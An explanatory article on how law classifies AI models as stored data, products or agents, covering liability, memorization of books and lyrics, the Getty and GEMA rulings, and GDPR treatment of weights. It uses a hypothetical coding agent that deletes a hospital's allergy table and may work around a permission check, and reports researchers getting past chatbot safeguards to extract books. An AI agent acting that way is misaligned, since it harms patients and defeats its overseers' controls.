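# Whether law and policy should treat AI models as stored data, tools or agents

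## What does it mean to treat an AI model as data, a tool or an agent?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a large set of numbers and a computer program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Courts, legislatures and regulators have to fit these models into legal categories older than the technology, and they do not all choose the same one. In some disputes a model counts as stored information, somewhat like a compressed archive of the material it learned from, and in others as a manufactured product, like a ladder or a car. Some scholars want courts to judge an AI's actions much as they judge an employee's. The choice affects who pays when something goes wrong, what an inspector can demand to see, and whether anyone has a duty to monitor a system that works toward a goal without a person operating it.

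### One coding assistant, from file to agent

A coding assistant, an AI product that helps programmers write software, begins as a file on a disk. The file holds the weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer goes through enormous amounts of text and code, predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights each time the prediction is wrong. The finished file contains only numbers, but the right request can sometimes make the model reproduce a passage of its training material almost word for word, which engineers call memorization. The model consists of the weights and the architecture that runs them, and it does nothing while it is stored on the disk.

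The company that trained the model, called the developer, then builds a product around it to sell. It adds a window where customers type, standing instructions that customers never see, filters, and a link to the customer's own files. The model and this surrounding software together are an AI system. A hospital buys a subscription for its programmers. The hospital is then the deployer, the party that puts the system to use.

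Finally the hospital lets the assistant run commands. A programmer asks it to repair a broken login page and goes to lunch. The system reads the code, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists what such coding assistants now do, from writing and debugging code to saving changes in the shared code store and installing them on a trial server. Although its weights are the same numbers that were stored in the file, the assistant is now an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings.

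So a sentence like "the model deleted the records" runs several objects together. The distinction has practical weight in Europe, where, as Nannini and colleagues point out, an agent built on another company's general-purpose model gives regulators two objects to supervise, the model and the system, often with a different company responsible for each. (The EU AI Act itself has no definition of "agent".)

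### What each classification makes a court examine

Classifying a model as data means examining what its file contains, for example whether it holds a copy of a novel or a person's medical history. A programmer who finds an AI assistant reproducing her code will want a judge to treat the model as data. German and British courts have already disagreed over whether a model's weights contain copies.

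The law usually classifies a tool that somebody sells as a product, though a tool that a firm builds and keeps for its own staff may never become one. Classifying an AI model as a product focuses attention on how people made it and what they told buyers about it. An injured person then looks for a defect, meaning a fault in the design, the manufacture or the warnings.

If an AI model were classified as an agent, a court would examine what the assistant did, in what order, with what information and toward what goal. It would also have to decide on attribution, which means legally treating an act or a state of mind as that of a particular person or company. The court could do both without the software being conscious or being treated as a person.

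Suppose the programmer asks the assistant to free up disk space, and it deletes the hospital's table of patient allergies. Searching the model's weights would reveal nothing useful. A review of the design might show that the developer never required confirmation before deletions. The log of commands might show, for example, that the assistant worked around a permission check, but an investigator who treats the model only as stored data would have no reason to ask for the log.

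### Who pays, in the ordinary vocabulary of liability

A patient then receives a drug she is allergic to and sues. Most of the argument in the later stages of this dispute relies on a few old legal ideas.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. For example, the patient would have to show that the hospital let the assistant work on live records without a backup and that a careful hospital would not have. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the deletion still happened, her claim would fail.

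Strict liability removes that defense. She must still prove her injury and its cause, but not carelessness. Many legal systems hold makers of defective products strictly liable, although disputes over whether a design was defective can still involve questions of reasonableness.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another party committed. The standard case is an employer whose driver runs someone over on a delivery. The employer has to pay even if it hired and trained the driver well, but only if the driver committed a wrong. Courts do not ordinarily treat software as capable of committing a legal wrong, so the hospital cannot be vicariously liable for the coding assistant's conduct unless the law first allows courts to assess that conduct.

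A legal person is an entity, such as a human or a company, that can hold rights and duties, own property and be sued in its own name. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) describe Western legal traditions as dividing the world into things, which people own, and persons, who hold rights and duties, and they argue that autonomous AI fits comfortably in neither group. If the assistant were a legal person, the patient could sue it directly, but even if she won, she could not collect damages unless someone had also given it money or insurance.

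### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. Under a 2023 definition, a system is an agent only if its actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone specifying its behavior in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read all seven as involving some degree of autonomy, meaning the capacity to act without step-by-step direction.

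The law of agency uses "agent" differently, to mean a person who acts for another, the principal, and can bind them, such as a lawyer who settles a case for a client. The agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and disclosure, and has limited authority. Economists borrowed the terms "principal" and "agent" for any delegation in which the party doing the work knows more than the party who ordered it, and may want something different.

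An AI agent is not necessarily an agent in the legal sense. A coding assistant that tidies a folder is an AI agent, but it doesn't legally bind anyone to anything. If it rents extra computing power with the hospital's credit card, the hospital may or may not have made a contract, and marketing the assistant as an "agent" does not settle the question.

### Are the models libraries or actors?

The legal argument rests on a disagreement about what large models are. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the view that models are intelligent agents. They start from how a language model works. It is a statistical summary of which words tend to follow which in a vast body of human writing, and paid workers add further human judgment by rating its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a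 cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants.

That groups large models with print and library catalogs, which let people use what other people know, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reduce complicated realities to something manageable, such as a price. An agent in their sense perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, and forms new goals. They think people see an agent in a chatbot for the same reason that they enjoy stories about Hercules or Peter Rabbit.

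Their policy advice follows from the comparison. Societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to markets with deposit insurance and securities regulators. They argue that large models will need similar institutions, and that someone will have to fight for them. One conflict they expect is between the people who produce information and the systems that distribute it cheaply. Authors and AI companies are now litigating a similar dispute.

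Farrell and colleagues allowed that artificial agents might exist one day, but treated that as a separate debate. That separation has become harder to maintain. Thirteen months later, Nannini and colleagues described AI agents operating at scale in customer service, recruitment and clinical decision support, most of them built around a language model. In *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

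Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, also favor a tool-based policy, but their case depends less on what a model is. The same institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents their view as a description of present AI, a forecast and a prescription. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Because they say "should", evidence that a system can run unsupervised does not refute their claim that people ought to supervise it. They discuss at length how to do so, through audits before and during use, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task needs. Under that rule, the coding assistant would never have had the power to delete the allergy table.

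They put the main responsibility for accidents on developers and deployers, with safety regulation where market pressure falls short. They want regulators to focus more on how AI is used than on how it is developed. They prefer liability to precautionary rules, but concede that causes can be hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage development. Above all, they favor resilience, meaning defenses that limit damage whatever its source, over attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. They argued this again in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), saying that restrictions on releasing models burden companies for what other people might do with their tools, and that rivals catch up within a few months at most.

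A review in Jotwell, an online journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, such as through AI that repeatedly improves itself.

### Agency as a pattern of behavior

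Other researchers think agency can be tested for. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit counts as an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not count, because it would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider. The test doesn't require knowing what the firm or the rock experiences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this to define "functional" agency, which includes producing actions toward an objective and representing how actions lead to outcomes.

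Kenton and colleagues say that under this test the training process is an agent but the trained program generally is not. Its weights no longer change once training ends, so it generally cannot adapt to a world in which its actions work differently. Farrell and Shalizi, on the other side of the debate, similarly write that language models are not optimizers, although optimizers adjust them during training. The two camps are therefore closer on the stored file than their slogans suggest. The coding assistant is a harder case. If a user tells it in plain English that a familiar command now erases files instead of copying them, it can choose another command without retraining. By the logic of the test, this looks like adaptation in the running system.

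Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no verdict and treat agency as a matter of degree. It rises as a system:

- reaches a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- affects the world with no human step in between;
- acts as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective;
- makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

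A search engine that returns ten links for a literature review scores low on agency, while a system that takes the topic, finds the papers and writes the review scores higher.

Chan and colleagues share the worry that companies could use talk of machine agency to shift blame to their software, but they argue that denying software can have agency makes it harder to notice when people have handed over control. They insist that humans remain responsible, and point out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. Negligent hiring concerns the employer's own carelessness, so the example shows one way to keep humans responsible but does not settle whether vicarious liability should extend to software.

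Kasirzadeh and Gabriel infer that more autonomous agents should receive more scrutiny. An agent that carries out a fixed workflow may need little, while one that acts independently may need strict safety checks and monitoring. Applying this principle requires measuring goal-directed behavior, which is difficult. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model move through mazes one step at a time. Rotating the maze or swapping start and finish made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it were pursuing the exit. It also fetched a key to open a locked door in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went toward it.

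The score doesn't show whether the model was aiming for the exit, drawn to keys, or just clumsy, and good behavior doesn't rule out a hidden aim that such behavior happens to serve. Arghal and colleagues therefore also decoded the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the maze. They concluded that assessors need to examine a system's internal workings as well as its behavior. They studied only one model in a toy environment, but an auditor of the hospital's assistant would face the same ambiguity with higher stakes.

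### A classification has a purpose

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues this in general terms, and the thermostat in Kenton and colleagues is an example. The thermostat alone fails their test, but it passes when the system includes the engineers who would have redesigned it for a different heater. In the hospital's case, an observer could draw the boundary around the weights, the running assistant, or the assistant and the company that keeps updating it.

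Judges routinely classify the same thing differently depending on the legal question. A car can be security for a loan, a defective product when its brakes fail, and a weapon in a murder trial, and these rulings do not conflict. The hospital's assistant could likewise be the subject of three lawsuits. A programmer might claim that the weights contain her code, the injured patient might claim that the design was defective, and a cloud company might seek payment for the servers that the assistant rented. A ruling that the weights contain a copy of the code would not affect the patient's claim.

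## Does a trained model contain copies of what it was trained on?

The programmer who finds her code in an assistant's output can more easily argue that the output is a copy than that the model's weights contain one. A program that matches hers line for line looks like a copy however the software produced it. If the weights do contain her code, the developer made a copy by training the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that anyone who downloads the weights to a company server would then make another, even if no user ever asks for the code. A hospital that downloaded the weights to run the assistant on its own machines would then be copying her code too.

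More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending, most of them about training. Until November 2025, courts and litigants paid little attention to whether the trained model itself contains copies. That month, courts in London and Munich ruled on the question a week apart and reached opposite results.

### How a text gets into the weights

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each adjustment of the weights during training slightly raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next in the text. Most passages lead to only a few of these adjustments, and millions of other passages change the same weights in other directions. This leaves general knowledge of the language, for example that "The dog barked at the" is more likely to be followed by "cat" than by "moon".

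Some passages occur thousands of times in the training data, such as the opening of a famous novel or a license notice that programmers paste into many projects. Each repetition adjusts the model toward predicting the same words, and the model may eventually assign nearly all the probability to the correct next word at every point in the passage. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that comes up 3 on 95% of rolls.

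The novel's text can be recovered from the model by supplying the opening words, which make the next word almost certain. Each added word then makes the following one almost certain too. But the weights contain no separate file of the novel, and even the people who trained the model generally can't identify which numbers hold it.

Suppose a passage has 50 words and the model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.99. If the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of getting the whole passage verbatim is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60%. At 0.9 per word, the chance falls to about 0.5%, so a thousand attempts would produce about five perfect copies. At 0.5 per word, it is less than one in a quadrillion, so a long verbatim match is very unlikely to be luck.

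These figures also depend on how the software picks its words. Under a setting called greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable word. A passage in which each word has a probability of 0.9 then comes out verbatim on every attempt, since no rival word can have a probability above 0.1. The same weights therefore reproduce the passage 100% of the time under greedy decoding, but only 0.5% of the time when the software picks words at random according to their probabilities. A judge deciding whether the weights contain a copy has to decide which setting matters.

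### What researchers have recovered

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments with 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorized some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of that book, it produced almost all the rest, and with greedy decoding it did so every time. In the samples that Lemley and Cooper print beside the original, most of the differences are in formatting or in spelling, which differs because the model wrote in American English and the researchers had a British edition.

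These results indicate that models contain copies of some books but not of most, which contradicts both the authors who say that a model is an archive of everything it has processed and the companies that say it learns only patterns. A finding about one book is also weak evidence about another book in the same model, or about the same book in a different model. That is a problem for anyone who sues on behalf of thousands of authors at once, since each work may need its own test.

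Commercial models are harder to study because outsiders see only what the product returns. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued a book's opening lines on request, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got past their safeguards. The researchers recovered about 77% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini and 70% from Grok. They recovered nearly 96% of a book in the best run with Claude, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. Some attempts on other books failed.

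The low figure for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence about what its weights contain, because a commercial system can include filters that block passages the model has memorized. A successful extraction is much stronger evidence. If the prompt contains only a few words of the book and the system has no internet access, the rest of the text must come from the weights.

### Two courts, one week apart

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Getty initially complained about the training, but dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. That left Getty with a claim of secondary infringement, which in English law covers importing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy" of a work.

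In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the judge accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, so a model that customers download could be one. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved copying, even if no photograph remains in it. The judge rejected this argument, holding that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Kangxin's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* recounts the judge's finding that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images and that no version of its weights ever had.

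In the Munich case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued over lyrics by nine authors that GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reproduce. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, prompts as simple as asking for the words of a song by its title reliably produced the lyrics or something very close.

On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights. It thought they were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by chance, and it did not require GEMA to identify which weights held them. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court counted probability values as one such form.

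Much of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA could show a judge lyrics that the model had produced. Getty's argument about the model did not depend on getting any photograph back out of it, so the judge had little reason to find that the model contained one. Her finding leaves open that image models sometimes memorize, and Lemley and Cooper cite research that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion itself. But the size of the model suggests that such images are rare. Emad Mostaque, a former head of Stability AI, boasted in 2022 that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, about enough for a letter or two of text. The file is too small to hold all the images, though it can hold a few that appeared often in the training data.

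Getty's decision to drop its training claim also mattered. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, which is critical of the Munich ruling, divides training into stages. Engineers make ordinary copies on disks and in memory when they collect and clean the data. While the weights are being adjusted, the copies are mostly temporary, and the computer overwrites them. The finished model needs its own analysis. Without proof of training in Britain, Getty could not use the earlier stages, where copying is hardest to deny, and had to argue about the finished model.

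The difference in statutes explains less of the disagreement between the two courts. The Munich court applied the general right of reproduction, while the London court applied a rule about dealing in infringing objects. But both had to decide whether the model file held a copy, and English law also treats storing a work electronically as reproducing it. An English judge who had seen GEMA's evidence could have found a copy without rejecting most of the *Getty* ruling.

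The courts still disagree to some extent. The London judge looked at the stored weights and saw the product of learned patterns, while the Munich judges looked at what the weights reliably produce. In 2026 the same Munich chamber went further in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about an AI music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3, formats that lose some detail but still count as copies, and says this directly contradicts *Getty*.

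Neither line of authority is settled. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A court of first instance issued the judgment against OpenAI, which had the right to appeal. *Suno* supports that judgment less than a second ruling normally would, because the same judges decided both cases.

### Is a memorized work in the model?

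A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor, take a view similar to the Munich one in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). They argue that people who look for copying in a chatbot's output are looking too late, because memorization happens during training, and a page of a novel that a chatbot prints was already memorized in its weights. They accept that much of what models learn is general and isn't a copy of any particular work. But if a model can generate long stretches of a book word for word, they say it contains at least those stretches.

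If a work can be reproduced from a model, American law could easily treat the model as a copy of that work. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. The work can be stored as numbers, as it is in an MP3 file, which needs a player to turn them into sound. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in a 2025 report, although Lemley and Cooper note that the report cited no cases to support it.

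Some critics reject the comparison with storage. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* objects that the argument assumes models are like storage devices that distribute works to their users. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, asks whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as reproduction. Kangxin proposes that a copy exists only if someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. That test would limit what counts as a copy, but it would not have protected OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for song lyrics is a normal use.

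A better reply is that a model's ability to produce a text is a matter of degree. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to practically any sequence of words, including novels that nobody has written. If being able to produce a text counted as containing it, every model would contain every book. The law therefore needs a threshold, and the arithmetic of the 50-word passage doesn't supply one. A passage looks like stored text if the model gives each word a probability of 0.99, but not if it gives each 0.5. At 0.9, the answer depends on how the software picks words.

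Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to set the threshold by function. On their prediction, a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get that work out. If the system instead assembles the text in response to particular prompts, from material that is not itself a copy, the output may infringe while the model does not. They think this is the likeliest result under current law and an unsatisfying one as policy. (Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of the main cases and had no clients as of July 2026.)

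The reply refutes any claim that a model is a copy of everything in its training data. It does not answer the case of Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, where Cooper and Grimmelmann have the stronger argument because a few opening words produce almost the whole book every time.

The functional test leaves unclear whose effort counts. Suppose a developer adds a filter that stops its chatbot from printing lyrics. An ordinary customer can no longer get them, but anyone with the weights still can. If courts consider how easily a customer can extract the lyrics, the filter could mean that the weights no longer count as containing a copy, even though they have not changed. If courts consider what an engineer with the weights could do, the filter is irrelevant, and companies that release their weights to the public would face the most direct evidence against them.

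### What American and EU judges have decided so far

American courts have ruled mainly on the copies that companies make to train models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two federal judges in California held in 2025 that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, the American defense for certain unlicensed copying. The *Kadrey* judge stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a federal court in Delaware rejected the fair use defense, primarily because Ross was building a legal research service that would compete with the one it had copied from.

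Judges have also rejected the broad claim that a model is an infringing derivative work just because its developer trained it on copyrighted material. According to Lemley and Cooper, no American court has yet faced the narrower claim that a model contains a copy of a particular memorized work.

The facts of the California cases did not require the courts to decide whether a trained model contains copies. The *Kadrey* judge found that even prompts designed to make Llama regurgitate text had produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, and J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs did not allege that infringing text had reached users. A plaintiff with evidence like GEMA's would present a different case, though a developer could still argue that the copy in the weights was fair use.

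*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, says that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot then reproduced them in answers. But Gemini can also fetch web pages while composing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An article's words can then reach the user even if they were never in the model's weights. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged the court to distinguish this process from learning, and warned that an ambiguous account of the technology could deprive society of some of the technology's benefits.

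At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google accepted that memorization was a risk. Google's lawyer acknowledged that it cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced these articles, Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reported.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser in the case, recommended in his opinion of 3 November 2026 that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of them, which is what the press publishers' right covers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He added that developers may generally train on protected works under the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated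 analysis of text to find patterns.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) states in a heading that using works for training involves reproducing them. He discusses the trained model separately, in the part he labels hypothetical, and warns there that some of his views are only provisional.

His general rule about training does not necessarily conflict with the Munich decisions. The court in *GEMA v OpenAI* accepted that the exception can cover copies made to analyze text, but held that a copy that stays in the weights afterward goes beyond analysis. The Court of Justice could settle that point for the whole EU, but if it follows his opinion, it will rule on chatbot answers and leave the weights for another case. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

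### What a successful owner can get, and from whom

GEMA won three kinds of remedy against OpenAI: an injunction against further use of the lyrics, disclosure of how OpenAI had used them, and damages. The *Suno* judgment was broader, although it covered only six songs. Conventus Law lists four acts that the court prohibited:

- copying the songs in the United States to train the model;
- copying them in Germany through memorization in the model;
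- making them available to the public by offering the model;
- copying them and communicating them to the public through its outputs.

The court also ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use and held it liable for damages. The German judges relied on a venue rule for collecting societies to rule on the training, applied American copyright law and rejected the fair-use defense. The Freelance reports that the judges also found Suno had got the songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. An American court need not follow a German reading of fair use, but a company that wants German customers has to take the ruling into account.

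The finding about the weights makes such an injunction harder to obey. A developer can comply with an order about outputs by installing a filter. An order about the copy in the model is another matter, because engineers generally cannot find the six songs in the file and cut them out. The company may have to retrain the model, buy a license or stop offering it in Germany. (An order to delete a whole model is also conceivable, and regulators have pursued that remedy mainly over personal data.)

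Disclosure may be more useful to the programmer than damages. She can test whether the assistant reproduces her code, but only the developer knows whether, and how often, it appeared in the training data. An order like the one against Suno could give her part of that information.

OpenAI argued in Munich that users were responsible for the outputs because they had typed the prompts. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, while users had asked only simple questions. The question would be harder if a user had spent hours tricking a chatbot into printing a novel.

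Szpunar proposes a different test for chatbots that fetch news articles. An answer can infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original, while an answer that only relates the facts generally does not infringe. It also matters whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. The provider would be responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to prevent it credibly and effectively. The second ground resembles negligence, since a provider with good safeguards could cite them in its defence. Safeguards matter less under the Munich reasoning, because it bases responsibility on how OpenAI built the models.

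The hospital also faces legal risk. If it publishes software that includes the programmer's code, it has copied her work itself, and in many countries she could get an injunction without proving that it knew about the copying or was careless. It could hardly blame the employee who was using the assistant, who may have only asked an AI agent to repair a login page and may not have read the result before the agent saved it.

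## What can regulators demand if a model counts as stored data?

Data protection law faces a dispute similar to the copyright one over what a model's weights contain, but about personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the personal data that an organization holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. If a model's weights count as personal data, a hospital that downloads the model may have to honor these rights for strangers whose details appeared in the training text.

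### Hamburg and the European board disagree

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) took the position in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024) uses the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). Software splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone. During training, the model learns that "Mü" is often followed by "ller", and in other contexts by "he", which makes "Mühe", the German word for effort. The commissioner regards this as a fact about the German language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that person owns.

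This argument is too broad because it applies to any text. The letters in a patient's file also mean nothing individually, but their order carries information, and a model can memorize that order.

The Hamburg commissioner's argument about effort is better. Under the Court's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner doubts that extracting training data meets this condition, because it takes expertise, may break German law, and requires the original training data to tell a leaked fact from an invented one. Researchers spent only $200 on queries in one case, but the commissioner notes that this figure leaves out their skill, their time and a comparison with nine terabytes of text. That is a fair point about measuring leaks across a whole model, but a woman who types in her own name can recognize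 her home address without making that comparison.

At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which rejects any general rule that trained models are anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account its cost and the state of the technology. A developer that claims anonymity has to document it.

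Read literally, the test means that one easily extracted address makes the model non-anonymous. The EDPB accepts that authorities might reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and one that anybody can download. Suppose the hospital trains its coding assistant further on support tickets that name patients. The model might pass the test while it stays on an internal network but fail if the hospital posts the same weights online.

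The Board's approach fits the evidence better than Hamburg's. Models memorize some books and not others, so a single answer seems unlikely to hold for every model and every person. But the Board's test is hard to meet, because a developer has to show that nobody among perhaps millions of people is at real risk, and testing can only make that plausible.

Other German authorities have leaned toward the Board. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), wrote that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the state's authority thinks numbers in an AI system may make a person identifiable. The law firm VISCHER takes a third view in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that the answer depends on who writes the prompts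 and who can see the output. None of these sources is a court ruling.

### What a person can ask for

HmbBfDI considers a person who enters her name into a company's chatbot and gets false information about herself. She can demand access, correction and, where the conditions are met, erasure, but these rights cover only the system's inputs and outputs, not the model itself. On this view, the hospital can store a language model on its server without any data protection duties toward the people mentioned in the training text, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully.

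In the Board's view, the same result follows only if the model is anonymous. The GDPR then does not apply to running it, although an authority can still penalize the developer for the training. If the model is not anonymous, a request for erasure can apply to the model itself. The hospital also has to check how the developer made it, for example where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The Board expects a more detailed check where the risks to people are higher. The GDPR covers the patient details that staff type into the model whether or not it is anonymous.

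The right of access is hard to apply to model weights, even when it covers them. A developer can't print out someone's data the way a hospital prints a patient's record, because the model has no separate record for each person. The developer could search the training data for the person's name, or question the model about them and send them the answers, which might be wrong.

False statements raise a different problem. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. In 2025 the group complained in Norway on behalf of a man who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and number of children. Presumably no document in the training data contained the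 accusation, so there was no stored copy to erase. Hamburg's focus on output suits this complaint because the man wanted the chatbot to stop calling him a murderer.

The definition of personal data may change. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The case concerned coded comments that an EU banking authority had passed to an accounting firm. That November the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that data would not necessarily be personal just because it could be used to identify someone. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the national governments rejected that change in their negotiating position of October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing definition still applies. A narrower definition could help a hospital that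 holds a model but has no realistic way to get anybody's details out of it.

### Taking one person out of the weights

A patient's details are as hard to remove from the weights as a song, because the same weights also contribute to predictions about other people with her name and about German grammar. HmbBfDI says that engineers cannot adjust particular weights without putting the whole model at risk. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which strengthening a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a chatbot talk about the bridge no matter what people asked. The experiment also showed that researchers can sometimes find a concept inside a model, though a famous bridge is easier to find than a private person who appeared on three web pages.

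The easiest substitute is an output filter that blocks answers mentioning Mia Müller. A developer can install it quickly, and it works on invented statements as well as memorized ones. But it may block answers about everyone else with her name, and, as with song lyrics, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

In unlearning, engineers change the weights by training the model a little further so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted information, while trying to preserve everything else. Success is hard to prove because the model may refuse a direct question but still reveal the information when someone phrases the request differently, or after a small amount of new training. The EDPB describes such methods as techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data, and lists them among safeguards that go beyond what the law requires.

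Retraining from scratch without her data is much more convincing, provided the developer finds every page that mentions her. However, retraining a large model after each request is far too expensive. The developer could collect requests and apply them when it trains the next version, but she would have to wait, and the old version might stay in use.

A filter is probably enough for a person who worries about what strangers read in a commercial chatbot's answers. If someone's address is in weights that anyone can download, a filter is not enough, and retraining may not help her either, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

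### Orders to destroy a model

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says that an authority may also order the developer to erase some or all of the training data, or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem, what it would cost and how serious the violation was.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has for years required companies to delete models built on personal data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading customers about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW had to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from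 children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete facial recognition models built on images of its customers.

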